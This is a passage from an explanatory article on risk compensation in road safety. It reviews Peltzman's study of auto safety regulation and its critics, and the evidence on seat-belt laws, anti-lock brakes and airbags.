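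LibreTexts puts the first three steps into a small model. Intensity equals the car's safety multiplied by the accident risk the driver accepts. The driver wants to maximize (1 − risk) × intensity. If the car's safety is 1, this product is (1 − risk) × risk, which is largest at a risk of 50%. The textbook uses unrealistically high risks to make its graphs easier to read.

If the car's safety doubles to 2, the driver maximises (1 − risk) × 2 × risk, which is still largest when the risk is 50%. The driver therefore doubles the intensity from 0.5 to 1, and the risk stays at 50%. An engineer who assumes that intensity stays at 0.5 would predict that the risk halves to 25%.

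| | Intensity | Accident risk | Share of benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old car | 0.50 | 50% | |
| Safer car, driving unchanged | 0.50 | 25% | None |
| Safer car, intensity limited to 0.75 | 0.75 | 37.5% | Half |
| Safer car, free choice of intensity | 1.00 | 50% | All |

The offset is complete because of the formula for the driver's satisfaction. Doubling the car's safety doubles satisfaction at every level of risk, so the best level stays the same. If the assumptions change slightly, so that heavy traffic, the police or the driver's own nerves keep intensity from rising above 0.75, half of the benefit remains, as the third row of the table shows.

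Economists explain the uncertainty about whether risk rises or falls by two opposing effects. Driving more intensely now adds less risk than before, so drivers are tempted to take more risk to do it, which is the substitution effect. But a safer car also makes them better off, and they may use part of that gain to lower their risk of death, which is the income effect. Risk rises if the substitution effect is stronger, falls if the income effect is stronger, and stays the same if they cancel out, as they do in the textbook's example. The theory therefore predicts some increase in intensity, but only data can show how large it is.

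The economist Armen Alchian illustrated the argument by proposing a spear on every steering wheel, pointing at the driver's heart. He was sure that people would stop tailgating. He was probably right, but the spear, like Evans's car full of dynamite, is a danger that nobody could overlook. Henderson gives a more ordinary example on Econlib. On a family holiday in the early 1990s, his young daughter wanted to undo her seat belt to reach a book, so he slowed from 65–70 mph to 55 and watched the road more closely until she had it. Henderson knew exactly when his daughter lost her protection, whereas a driver who buys a new car with a better windscreen has no similar moment when the change in protection is obvious.

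### Peltzman's projection

To measure the effect of the standards, Peltzman had to estimate how many people would have died without them. Deaths per mile had been falling for most of the century for other reasons, so he could not simply compare the years before and after. According to Vrolix, Peltzman took American data for 1947 to 1972 and fitted an equation to the years before regulation, relating the death rate to the cost of accidents, income, alcohol, speed, the number of young people and a time trend. The equation was in logarithms, so its coefficients link percentage changes. A coefficient of 0.5 on alcohol, for instance, would mean that 10% more drinking goes with about 5% more deaths.

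Peltzman then used the equation to predict deaths in the years of regulation. If the standards had worked, actual deaths should have been far lower than predicted. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without the new equipment, which means the equipment should have cut deaths by one sixth. Peltzman found that deaths were barely below the prediction and called the offset "virtually complete". Death rates were falling by 1970, but he denied that the standards had made them fall faster.

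In his summary, Peltzman names two things that could account for the missing benefit: drivers' response to the devices, and "nonregulatory demand for safety", meaning that people would have wanted safer cars even without a law. If buyers would have got padded dashboards anyway, the law achieved less than engineers thought, but not because anyone drove more dangerously. So even if Peltzman's total was right, risk compensation may not have cancelled the whole engineering effect.

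The evidence for riskier driving was that, in the national figures over time, fewer occupants died than expected, while more pedestrians died and there were more nonfatal accidents. The fourth step of the theory predicts this pattern. If the equipment had been useless, total deaths would also have stayed the same, but pedestrian deaths would not have risen. However, Peltzman did not find this pattern when he compared data across places.

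Peltzman was more certain about the death rate than about drivers' behaviour. In a passage quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), the result he put forward "most confidently" was that regulation had not affected the highway death rate. A summary of his *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), a shorter book on the same subject, says only that the evidence is "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking". Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), an admiring magazine profile from March 1976, dropped this caution and told readers that thanks to him "we know" the required improvements had caused a large increase in accidents.

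### The critics

The first detailed attack appeared within a year, together with Peltzman's answer, in Joksch and Peltzman's *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (1976). Joksch argued that Peltzman had chosen some of his variables arbitrarily, that some rose and fell together, and that important factors were missing. When he reconstructed the equations for the national figures, he found them too unstable to predict anything. He also argued that the results across places differed from the national results on important factors, and that Peltzman's conclusions about young drivers did not match their accident record.

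This instability is to be expected, because Peltzman estimated the effects of six variables from only about twenty annual figures, covering 1947 to the mid-1960s. Income and a time trend both rise in most years, so their effects are hard to separate. Many different equations would fit those years about equally well but give different projections for later years. Joksch built a mock model of pedestrian deaths to show how easily such trends mislead.

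The injury researcher Leon Robertson (1977) reanalysed the study in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*. He objected first that the death rates combined different kinds of vehicle. The standards applied to cars, but Peltzman counted motorcyclists among the people outside cars. If more people take up motorcycling, more motorcyclists will die even if car drivers behave as before, and Peltzman's figures would make it look as if reckless car drivers had caused those extra deaths.

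Robertson's other main criticism was that the model failed to predict death rates even before regulation. This is more damaging, because Peltzman's conclusion depends on the gap between predicted and actual deaths. If the equation is wrong about years without federal standards, a similar error in later years is not evidence of what the standards did. Robertson adjusted the model to account for cars and motorcycles and removed the proxy measures that he thought distorted it. The revised model indicated that regulation had reduced deaths. By his analysis, seat belts and the federal standards had substantially reduced deaths among car occupants, regulation had not changed pedestrian deaths, and there was no sign of riskier driving in the regulated cars.

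Robertson's case against Peltzman's theory itself is weaker. He presents the theory as a claim that drivers take risks to save time they can use to earn more money. But Peltzman's driving intensity also included thrills, so much of the theory would hold even if no driver hurried to earn more.

Other economists then tried to correct Peltzman's model. In *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, Graham and Garber (1984) found that reasonable changes to his equation changed the results a great deal. They estimated that the standards saved tens of thousands of lives during the 1970s. In *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, Garbacz (1985) re-estimated the basic model with richer data. He also found that the laws had made a difference, and saw little or no evidence that drivers had offset their effect.

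Crandall and Graham's *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (1984) gave the estimate most favourable to Peltzman among these. They extended the data to 1981 and added car weight and the shares of traffic on rural roads, on limited-access highways and in trucks. The mix of roads matters because some kinds are much deadlier per mile than others. They found that regulation was associated with somewhat more deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, as Peltzman had said. But the increase was much too small to cancel the fall in deaths inside cars, and they concluded that the engineering effects appeared to "swamp" the behavioural response.

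These re-estimates are not independent, because Graham worked on both of the 1984 papers and much of the data covers the same country in the same years. The re-estimates all show that the standards saved lives, but they differ on whether drivers compensated a little or hardly at all. This evidence is enough to reject a complete offset, but not to settle on a value for f.

Peltzman later accepted part of the criticism. In an interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he called the study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. But he thought it had given a provocative answer to a good question. He also called it "ridiculous" to think he was against wearing seat belts. He argued that regulation stops people from doing something without removing their reason for wanting to do it, so some of them will find another way.

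He adds in the interview that his critics accept the basic theory and dispute only the size of the response. This is true of Crandall and Graham, but Robertson rejected the theory of driver behaviour as well. Peltzman now remembers finding more but milder accidents, with no change in the number of drivers killed. In 1975 he had reported fewer occupant deaths and more pedestrian deaths. If driver deaths had stayed level while pedestrian deaths rose, the standards would probably have made the roads deadlier overall.

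### How much of the benefit drivers cancel

Later studies of many safety measures usually find some offset, but less than half of the engineering effect, which puts f between 0 and −0.5 in Evans's formula. This range is rough because it draws on different measures and methods, and it may not hold for any particular device. If Peltzman's engineers were right that the standards would cut deaths by one sixth without any offset, the standards would still have cut them by more than 8%, or over 5,000 in the example of 60,000 deaths. By Hedlund's conditions, the offset for the 1960s equipment should be near the low end, since drivers could feel so little of it.

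A disappointing death rate alone does not establish the offset. LibreTexts reports that American deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.17 in 2017, a drop of about a third. It argues that they should have fallen much further because cars had become so much safer, but does not calculate how far. It also mentions phones and texting as possible causes, and drivers may well look at their phones regardless of how safe their cars are.

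The official estimate of lives saved has the opposite weakness. The federal safety agency, NHTSA, calculates that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, with the annual figure rising from 115 to 27,621. NHTSA evaluated the technologies one by one and used a statistical model to estimate their combined effect. This method can estimate how many more people would have died in the same crashes without the equipment, but it is likely to miss crashes that happened only because drivers felt safe. Even so, if riskier driving had caused half as many deaths as the equipment prevented, the net gain would still be about 300,000 lives.

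Motor racing produced a clearer case of more crashes with less harm. A 2010 study by Pope and Tollison, which Henderson quotes on Econlib, examined the American stock-car series NASCAR after it required drivers to wear a head and neck restraint. Serious injuries almost disappeared, while accidents per race increased. Racing drivers have a strong incentive to use up a safety margin, since they win by going faster, yet they kept nearly all of the protection, and the extra crashes mainly wrecked cars. A rise in accidents therefore does not by itself show that a safety device has failed.

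Henderson also questions whether the offset is simply a loss. He was at the seminar where Peltzman first presented the study, and objected that driving more intensely benefits drivers by saving them time. If a driver gives up some of the extra safety for a shorter journey, an economist can count both the saved time and the remaining safety as gains from the safer car. This reasoning holds as long as the risk falls on the person who chose it. A pedestrian hit by a faster car gets none of the saved time, so the dispute over who died matters even to an economist who accepts drivers' choices about their own safety.

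National totals cannot easily settle that dispute. Old and new cars shared the road for years after 1968, and yearly counts of pedestrian deaths do not separate people hit by old cars from those hit by new ones. If Peltzman was right, cars built to the new standards should have hit more pedestrians per mile than older cars with similar drivers. Even that comparison could be biased by self-selection, because drivers choose their cars. For this reason, Clifford Winston, Fred Mannering and a colleague later argued for using data on individual drivers.

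## Seat-belt laws

Seat-belt laws are a better test of risk compensation than the standards Peltzman studied. Drivers fasten the belt themselves, so they know they have it, whereas few think about a collapsible steering column. A law also puts belts on people who had not chosen to wear them. This matters because people who choose to wear belts tend to be more careful drivers anyway, so comparing them with people who don't could wrongly suggest that belts make drivers cautious. *Seat Belt Usage and Risk Taking in Driving Behavior* (1980), for example, found that drivers without belts on a freeway near Detroit followed the car ahead more closely than drivers with belts.

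Seat belts protect people so well in a crash that drivers who respond by taking more risks have a lot of safety to lose. NHTSA estimates that deaths would fall by 45% if everyone in the front seats always wore a belt, according to Virginia Tech's *If you think seatbelt use inconvenient, consider the inconvenience of being injured* (2013). In *Seatbelt use and risk of major injuries sustained by vehicle occupants*, Fouda Mbarga, Abubakari and colleagues (2018) combined eleven studies and found that belts roughly halved the risk of major injury. The dispute is about whether belted drivers have more crashes, and whom they hit.

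### Adams and the Isles report

In *The Efficacy of Seat-Belt Legislation* (1981), the geographer John Adams, the best-known opponent of belt laws, compared road deaths in 18 countries. Deaths fell after the oil shortages of 1973, and fell most in countries without belt laws. In countries with laws, more people wore belts, but total deaths did not fall by a corresponding amount. Adams concluded that belts encouraged bad driving.

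Britain was then debating a belt law. In July 1981 the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA) wrote to all members of Parliament, urging them to vote for it and telling them that Adams's thesis "remains unproven" (letter published in Adams (2009), *Seat belts*). The Department of Transport had already commissioned a critique of Adams's work from J. E. Isles, who examined eight of the European countries. According to Adams's *Seat belt legislation and the Isles Report*, Isles also found no detectable change in death rates after belt laws. His report was ready more than three months before the parliamentary debate, but the department did not publish it. That October an MP asked for a study of accident trends in countries with belt laws, and the transport secretary replied that the government had already studied their experience (Hansard (1981)).

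The department should have let Parliament see the report, but Isles's findings are weaker evidence for compensation than they sound. Many belt laws would have had no detectable effect on total deaths even if nobody had changed how they drove. In another chapter, *Restraint-Use Laws, Use Rates, and Field Effectiveness* (Science Serving Society, 1991), Leonard Evans attributes this to selective recruitment, meaning that the first people to obey a belt law are mostly careful drivers. Averaging seven estimates, he found that unbelted drivers were 53% more likely than belted ones to be involved in a crash.

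If a law raised belt use from 20% to 40% and the new wearers were average drivers, deaths among the people it covers would fall by about 9%. Evans calculates that selective recruitment reduces this to 6.7%. Since the law typically covers well under half of all road users, total deaths would fall by only about 3%, which is easy to miss amid the normal variation in a country's figures. Some of the European laws had little effect on belt use. West Germany's 1976 law, for instance, raised it only from 32% to 50%. The oil crisis also makes comparisons between countries in these years harder, because it may have affected driving more in some than in others.

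### Experiments with and without a belt

For *An Experimental Test of Risk Compensation*, Fredrick Streff and Scott Geller built a clay go-kart track and asked 56 people to drive quickly but at a comfortable speed for two sets of 15 laps. Half of the drivers wore a belt for the first set, and half of each group then switched, so a quarter of the drivers wore a belt in both sets, a quarter in neither, a quarter only in the first and a quarter only in the second.

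Streff and Geller found no compensation when they compared different people. Drivers with belts were no faster than drivers without them, and did not feel safer. But when they compared each person's two sets of laps, drivers who put a belt on for the second set felt safer and sped up more than those who had worn one all along. Geller argues in ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless* that only the comparison within each person tests the theory directly, because the theory is about people who notice that they have become safer. Comparing different people can also hide a small effect of the belt, because some people drive much faster than others.

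Several details make the result less convincing. The drivers who put a belt on had been the slowest group in the first set, so they had the most room to speed up. They did not speed up significantly more than the drivers who never wore a belt, which is the comparison that should show the effect of putting one on. Drivers who took their belts off felt less safe but did not slow down. The track was also so bumpy that the belt often locked and held the driver in the seat, whereas on a paved road drivers hardly feel it.

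Deaths in the Netherlands fell less than expected after its belt law, either because the law had mainly reached careful drivers or because new wearers had become less careful. Dutch researcher Wiel Janssen ran a similar test with real cars on a motorway, described in *Seat Belt Wearing and Driving Behaviour* (1994). People who normally refused to wear belts drove the same route once with a belt and once without. ISHN reports that they drove faster with the belt on, followed other cars more closely, changed lanes at higher speeds and braked later when approaching an obstacle.

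This is the strongest evidence that belts can make drivers less careful, because Janssen compared the same people on the same road and they had not chosen to wear the belt. But they disliked belts, and an experimenter had just asked them to wear one, so they were probably unusually aware of it, while someone who has worn a belt for a year may hardly notice it.

Racing drivers seem to compensate too. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit, who also studied the Guardian Cap, found in 2007 that NASCAR drivers raced more recklessly when their cars became safer. But racing drivers win by going faster, so their response is weak evidence of how strongly ordinary drivers react to a seat belt.

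### How much faster a driver would have to go

To cancel the benefit of a seat belt, a driver would have to go roughly 16% faster, for example 116 km/h instead of 100. This estimate assumes that a belt cuts the driver's risk of death by 45%, and it uses a common rule of thumb that the risk of a fatal crash rises with the fourth power of speed. With 55% of the risk remaining, extra speed would have to multiply it by 1/0.55, or about 1.82, to restore the original risk. The fourth root of 1.82 is about 1.16, which gives the 16% increase in speed.

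| Increase in speed after putting on a belt | Driver's risk of death, compared with no belt | Share of the belt's benefit lost | Risk to people outside the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% lower | None | Unchanged |
| 4% | 36% lower | About a fifth | 17% higher |
| 8% | 25% lower | Nearly half | 36% higher |
| 16% | About the same | All | About 80% higher |

The last column assumes that the same rule applies to pedestrians and cyclists, who get no protection from the driver's belt. The rule describes how fatal crashes change with the average speed of traffic, so it is only an approximation for a single driver. Drivers could also compensate by following other cars more closely or paying less attention.

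The go-kart drivers fell far short of 16%. By a rough calculation from the experiment's statistical results, lap times improved by about 4 percentage points more for drivers who switched to wearing a belt than for those who were always belted. If drivers on real roads responded like this, they would keep about four fifths of the belt's protection but put other people in more danger.

### Drivers in Newfoundland and England

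In the Canadian province of Newfoundland, belt use rose from 16% to 77% of drivers after a seat-belt law took effect. In *Mandatory Belt Use and Driver Risk Taking*, Lund and Zador (1984) used neighbouring Nova Scotia for comparison because it had no such law and belt use there did not change. Before and after the law took effect, they measured how fast drivers went, how closely they followed the car ahead, what gaps they accepted when turning left across traffic, and whether they stopped at amber lights.

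Newfoundland drivers' behavior barely changed relative to that of Nova Scotia drivers, except that they became relatively slower on four-lane expressways. If the 61% of drivers who had started wearing belts had each driven 16% faster, average speeds would have risen by about 10%, which Lund and Zador would almost certainly have noticed. If they had each driven 4% faster, the average would have risen by only 2 or 3%, which is harder to detect, but speeds on the expressways fell relative to those in Nova Scotia.

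Measurements in England after its seat-belt law gave a similar result. Drivers took sharp bends more slowly eight to nine months after the law than they had a year earlier. Women, but not men, drove faster on straight two-lane roads. Following distances and speeds on four-lane roads did not change.

Geller's objection to comparing different people is weak here, since most of the drivers on these roads before the law presumably still drove there afterwards. How long they had been wearing belts may matter more. The go-kart drivers went from one condition to the other within minutes, while many drivers in England had been wearing belts for months when the researchers measured their speed. If people compensate because a belt feels new, the effect should fade as they get used to it. In that case, Janssen's results and those from Newfoundland could both be right.

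### Deaths in the American states

In December 1984, New York became the first American state to require seat-belt use, and nearly all the others followed over the next decade or so. Because the states passed their laws at different times, Cohen and Einav could compare states that had just passed one with states that had not in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003). They used data on traffic deaths and belt use in all 50 states and Washington, DC, from 1983 to 1997, though belt-use figures were missing for some of the early years.

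They looked separately at deaths among people in cars and deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. If belts make drivers careless, more people outside cars should die when belt use rises, as Peltzman had reported in his national figures.

Simply comparing belt use with deaths would be misleading, because danger also leads people to wear belts. Occasional users, for example, are more likely to buckle up on high-speed roads, according to Virginia Tech. Cohen and Einav therefore first estimated how much the laws had raised belt use. Primary enforcement laws, which let police stop a car just because someone was unbelted, raised it by about 22 percentage points. Secondary enforcement laws, which let police fine people for being unbelted only after stopping them for another offence, raised it by about 11 points. They then tested whether deaths changed with belt use, counting only the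 changes in belt use that the laws explained.

The method used makes a great difference to the result:

| Method | Change in deaths of car occupants when belt use rises by 10% | Change in deaths of other road users |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing all states and years | +1.1% | +1.6% |
| Comparing each state with itself over time | −0.5% | −1.2% |
| Using only changes in belt use due to laws | −1.3% | −0.4%, not distinguishable from zero |

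On the first line, belt use appears to increase deaths both inside and outside the car. Cohen and Einav suspect that some earlier support for Peltzman came from this kind of comparison. On the last line, belts save people in the car and have no clear effect on anyone else. This method is valid only if the laws affect deaths solely through belt use and states did not pass them because deaths were already rising. Cohen and Einav found no link between earlier trends in deaths and the timing of the laws.

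Their result doesn't rule out some compensation, because the margin of error on the last figure includes a 2% rise in deaths among other road users. About 5,000 of these road users die each year in the United States, so a 2% rise would mean 100 more deaths. But a 1.3% fall in the roughly 35,000 deaths among car occupants would save about 450 people, so belts would still prevent many more deaths than they caused.

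One of Cohen and Einav's results does point towards compensation. In one version of their model, primary enforcement laws were associated with about 9% more deaths among people outside cars. Cohen and Einav doubted that belts were the reason, because deaths in this group did not rise with belt use itself. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) repeated the study with data up to 2019 in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, and the increase was no longer statistically significant. They found that primary laws cut deaths in cars by 5 to 9%, and most of their models showed no effect on other people. However, when they gave larger states more weight, three of four models showed more deaths outside cars after states moved from secondary to primary enforcement. A small effect on pedestrians and cyclists therefore remains possible.

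The laws also saved fewer people than officials had expected. Cohen and Einav predicted that a rise in belt use from 68% to 90% would prevent 1,500 to 3,000 deaths a year, while the government predicted 5,536. Cohen and Einav attribute this gap of about half or more to the government's method, not to riskier driving. The government relied on belt use among drivers in fatal crashes rather than among drivers in general.

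Canadian data show a smaller shortfall. In *An empirical test of the offset hypothesis*, Sen expected greater belt use to reduce driver deaths by 29%, but found a reduction of 21% across the provinces. This makes f about −0.28 in Evans's formula. Sen regards this as modest evidence of compensation. Selective recruitment could explain some of the gap.

### Britain's 1983 law

Britain's law took effect on 31 January 1983 and quickly raised belt use in the front seats from about 40% to 90%. It covered so many people that a large effect should have been easy to see. From February to December 1983, deaths among the people it covered were 23% lower than in the same months of 1982. Researchers who visited 15 hospitals found that 25% fewer car occupants needed admission.

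Adams remained unconvinced, and the government asked two statisticians who had not worked for the transport department, Andrew Harvey and James Durbin, to examine the monthly figures. Science Serving Society reports their estimates of how casualties changed:

| | Killed | Killed or seriously injured |
|---|---|---|
| Car drivers | −18% | −23% |
| Front-seat passengers | −25% | −30% |
| Rear-seat passengers | +27% | +3% |
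| Pedestrians | +8% | −0.5% |
| Cyclists | +13% | +5% |

Of the five increases, only the rise in deaths among rear-seat passengers was clearly more than chance. The law did not cover the back seat, and some passengers apparently moved there to avoid wearing a belt, including one Evans knew of. The increases in pedestrian and cyclist deaths were of borderline statistical significance. Harvey and Durbin could not explain them, but were reluctant to blame drivers' behaviour, partly because serious injuries had not risen in the same way. Adams could reply that faster cars turn injuries into deaths. But faster cars should also turn slight injuries into serious ones, which would raise the combined number of pedestrians killed or seriously injured, and that number did not rise.

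Complete compensation would have raised total pedestrian deaths by about 40%, rather than 8%. About half of all drivers had started wearing belts, and if each of them had sped up by 16%, the risk they posed to pedestrians would have risen by about 80%.

A smaller offset is harder to rule out. Front-seat occupants made up 37% of road deaths, so a 20% fall among them would lower the total by about 7%. An 8% rise in pedestrian deaths could cancel much of that reduction, because pedestrians account for a large share of road deaths. Another analysis of long-term trends estimated that total deaths per kilometre travelled fell by 6.2% with the law, with a plausible range of 2 to 10%.

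Adams also pointed out that new breath tests for drink-driving came in at about the same time as the belt law. The tests may have saved some of the lives credited to belts. But fewer drunk drivers should have made everyone safer, including pedestrians and people in the back seat, and deaths in those groups rose. Breath tests are therefore a poor explanation for a fall confined to the groups the belt law covered. They do make the pedestrian figures harder to interpret, because if they were saving pedestrians, some other change must have been killing more of them than the 8% rise suggests.

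Switzerland introduced a seat-belt law in 1976, dropped it in 1977 and brought in a new one in 1980. Evans reports clear effects on casualties at each change. Another safety measure could have coincided with one of these changes, but it is unlikely to have coincided with all three.

Evans estimates in Science Serving Society that f for belt laws is between −0.1 and 0.2. The British figures show how much such an estimate depends on assumptions. Belt use rose from 40% to 90%, for which his formula predicts 26% fewer front-seat deaths. Harvey and Durbin's figures average a 20% fall, which gives an f of about −0.2 and suggests risk compensation. But observers counted belts in daylight, and people wear them less at night, when many fatal crashes happen. If average use was four fifths of the daytime figure, the formula predicts a fall of 17%, and f becomes about +0.2, which suggests extra caution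 instead.

The British figures rule out Adams's strongest claim, that the law saved no lives in the front seats, but they do not support every claim made for the law either. According to Adams's *Myth Inflation*, the Department of Transport said in October 1985 that the law was saving 200 lives a year. By the law's 25th anniversary, RoSPA was claiming 60,000 lives in total, or about 2,400 a year. Adams also objected on moral grounds to the view that a measure is acceptable as long as it saves more motorists than it kills pedestrians and cyclists, in an open letter to a parliamentary road-safety group (*Seat belts*). The British data cannot show whether the law saved motorists at the expense of pedestrians and cyclists.

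## Anti-lock brakes, stability control and automatic emergency braking

Seat belts only help once a crash has begun. Carmakers have since added devices meant to prevent crashes, and if Elvik is right, drivers should compensate more for these. Anti-lock brakes seem to support this prediction, because they saved far fewer lives than engineers had expected from track tests. Stability control and automatic emergency braking do not support it, since both have greatly reduced crashes on ordinary roads.

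| Device | What it does | What the driver notices |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-lock brakes | Release and reapply the brakes many times a second when a wheel is about to lock, so that the driver can still steer | The pedal shudders during very hard braking or on a slippery road |
| Airbag | Inflates in a crash | Nothing before a crash |
| Stability control | Brakes individual wheels when the car starts to skid or stops following the steering | Usually nothing; sometimes a light on the dashboard |
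| Automatic emergency braking | Detects an obstacle ahead, usually warns the driver, and brakes if the driver does not | Occasional warnings, some of them false, and very rarely a sudden stop |

Even in an emergency, many drivers don't activate their anti-lock brakes. In a test-track experiment described in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2002), researchers suddenly moved a Styrofoam car into the path of drivers who thought they were in a study of normal driving. On dry pavement, 69% of them pressed the pedal too weakly to activate the system, though 97% activated it on wet pavement.

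In a national telephone survey for the same programme, many drivers did not know what anti-lock brakes did, and 18% did not know whether their own car had them. These drivers are very unlikely to have relied on the brakes. But some owners thought the brakes let them follow other vehicles more closely, as the theory of risk compensation predicts.

### The Munich taxis

The best-known experiment on anti-lock brakes took place at a Munich taxi company in the early 1980s, when few cars had them. The German researchers Aschenbrenner and Biehl, who describe it in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, were testing the prediction of Wilde's theory that the brakes would not reduce accidents in the long run. They randomly assigned drivers to cabs with or without anti-lock brakes, which ruled out self-selection.

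Wilde later reported that the company's cabs had 747 accidents from 1981 to 1983. Cabs with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents than those without, though the difference could easily have been due to chance, and their accidents were no less severe. Their drivers had somewhat fewer accidents that were their fault but had more that were not their fault.

In 1985 and 1986 the researchers studied the drivers' behaviour. They hid sensors in ten cabs with anti-lock brakes and ten without, and recorded acceleration and braking over more than 3,000 hours. Extremely hard braking was more common in the cabs with anti-lock brakes. Observers then posed as passengers on 113 trips along the same 18 km route, 57 of them in cabs with anti-lock brakes. The observers did not know which brakes a cab had, and the drivers did not know anyone was watching them.

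Drivers with anti-lock brakes took bends more sharply, kept to their lane less accurately, merged less smoothly and had more conflicts with other traffic. They drove faster at only one of the four points where observers recorded speed. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how much the brakes helped in certain conditions.

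This is some of the best evidence that a safety device makes people drive less carefully. The drivers had not chosen their brakes, and the observers didn't know which type of brakes a cab had, so their expectations could not have biased the results. The hard braking is more ambiguous, because drivers may have braked later, but a car whose wheels don't lock can also slow down more sharply when the driver stamps on the pedal.

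The accident figures are weaker evidence that riskier driving cancelled out the whole benefit of anti-lock brakes. If the two groups of cabs covered the same distance, chance alone could easily make their accident totals differ by up to 14%. NHTSA's 2009 estimate of the long-term effect of anti-lock brakes on American cars was a 6% reduction in crashes overall, which the Munich study could easily have missed. Much of a cab's city driving is also too slow for the system to activate often, so the brakes might have prevented few accidents even if drivers had not changed their behavior.

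The additional accidents in which the cab driver was not at fault may have nothing to do with carelessness. In crash records from five American states, cars with anti-lock brakes were 32% less likely than other cars to run into the vehicle ahead on wet roads, but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. A car that stops in a shorter distance gives the driver behind less time to react, so a following car with ordinary brakes is more likely to hit it, even if both drivers are as careful as before.

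Wilde also reports that the researchers followed the company for a fourth year. Cabs with and without anti-lock brakes still had about the same overall accident rate, but those with anti-lock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads, where the system should help most. Accidents across the whole fleet fell sharply that year, after the company began making drivers pay part of the repair costs and threatened to dismiss those with the worst records. Wilde's theory predicts that such penalties will reduce accidents where better brakes don't. However, the researchers only compared one period with another, and the penalties also gave drivers a reason not to report small accidents.

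### Fewer collisions, more cars off the road

Larger crash studies found that anti-lock brakes made some crashes rarer and others more common. A 2004 report from Monash University in Australia found 18% fewer crashes between vehicles and 35% more in which a car ran off the road. NHTSA's preliminary evaluation of anti-lock brakes on American cars had found the same pattern. On wet roads, cars with the system had 24% fewer fatal crashes with other vehicles but 28% more fatal run-off-road crashes (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2001, *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*).

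The extra run-off-road crashes may have happened because drivers with anti-lock brakes took bends too fast. But drivers who go too fast should also hit more pedestrians, and in the American records, cars with anti-lock brakes hit fewer. Drivers may still have gone faster, since being able to steer while braking may have helped them avoid some pedestrians. Any increase in speed, however, was not enough to cancel the benefit to pedestrians.

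NHTSA tested several explanations that do not involve extra risk-taking. One was that frightened drivers often brake hard and jerk the steering wheel. With ordinary brakes, the front wheels lock and the car slides straight ahead however the driver steers. With anti-lock brakes, the car still steers, so it may miss the obstacle but leave the road. NHTSA's researchers saw drivers steer too much in a simulator and on a test track, but few went off the road.

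Anti-lock brakes worked well on nearly every surface, but on loose gravel they lengthened stopping distances by an average of 27%. The telephone survey suggested that drivers may also misunderstand the shuddering pedal and take their foot off it when they should keep pressing. None of these explanations accounted for the whole increase in run-off-road crashes.

In Britain, women and older men had more accidents in cars with anti-lock brakes, even if they knew about the system. TRL, the British transport research laboratory, suggested that younger men may be better able to press the pedal hard enough. If risk compensation were the main cause, we might expect young men to have the worst results, since they are usually the most willing to take risks.

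Later American studies had mixed results. A 2000 study that counted crashes of every severity found that anti-lock brakes seemed to prevent run-off-road crashes as well. NHTSA's 2009 evaluation still found more fatal run-off-road crashes. The added deaths roughly equalled the lives saved among pedestrians and on wet roads, so the net effect on deaths was close to zero. Crashes as a whole fell by 6%. If the engineers' forecasts were right, f in Evans's formula would therefore be near −1 for deaths, but not for all crashes.

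### Do drivers with anti-lock brakes go faster?

Mazzae and colleagues also looked for compensation on public roads. For the 2001 study, they set up laser speed guns and video cameras on bridges over four Ohio highways with a speed limit of 65 mph. They recorded 9,968 number plates and used vehicle records to identify which cars had anti-lock brakes. Cars with anti-lock brakes were slightly faster at every site, but the difference was not statistically significant. Newer cars were significantly faster and more likely to have anti-lock brakes, which could explain the small difference. Mazzae and colleagues concluded that drivers were not adapting to anti-lock brakes in ordinary traffic. This goes too far, since drivers on a divided highway seldom need to brake hard and might well take extra risks on wet bends or in city traffic instead.

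The 2002 study followed twelve commuters in central Ohio. Each drove a Chrysler Concorde for one month with working anti-lock brakes and one month with the system's fuse removed. While the system was off, the researchers hid its badges and warning lights. They told the drivers the study was about testing sensors. Mazzae and colleagues found no significant difference between the two months in speed, following distance, lane changes or steering. The same instruments were sensitive enough to detect differences between drivers aged 18–25 and those aged 40–60.

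The drivers in this study were their own comparison group, as in Janssen's seat-belt experiment. But there were only twelve of them, they spent most of their time on fast roads, and nobody drew their attention to the brakes. By contrast, Smiley and Rochford explained the benefits of anti-lock brakes to 40 drivers on a closed course and let half of them practise emergency stops for 30 minutes. Those who had practised drove faster than people with ordinary brakes, while those who had only heard the explanation did not drive significantly faster.

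These results are consistent with the Munich study if people compensate only after they have felt what the brakes can do. The Munich cab drivers drove all day in city traffic, in all weather, so they had plenty of chances to learn. A commuter on a dry Ohio highway might go for months without triggering the system. By this reasoning, the Munich results apply to professional drivers and perhaps to people in snowy places, but most car owners would compensate less.

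Taxi drivers in Oslo also seem to have responded to anti-lock brakes. In *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997), researchers secretly measured how taxis drove in ordinary traffic. Taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle ahead more closely than those without, but airbags made no detectable difference. This supports Elvik's view, though the drivers were not randomly assigned to their cars.

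### Airbags and the drivers of Washington State

Winston, Maheshri and Mannering reached a different conclusion about airbags in their 2006 paper *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*. They used records of individual drivers in Washington State rather than the national totals that had caused Peltzman so much trouble. The records covered 1992 to 1996, when many people were acquiring their first car with airbags or anti-lock brakes. They modelled both who acquired these cars and who crashed, to separate the effect of the devices from the effect of the kind of driver who chose them.

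Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to acquire both devices. Once the model allowed for this, neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries. The three economists concluded that drivers had traded all the extra safety for quicker trips.

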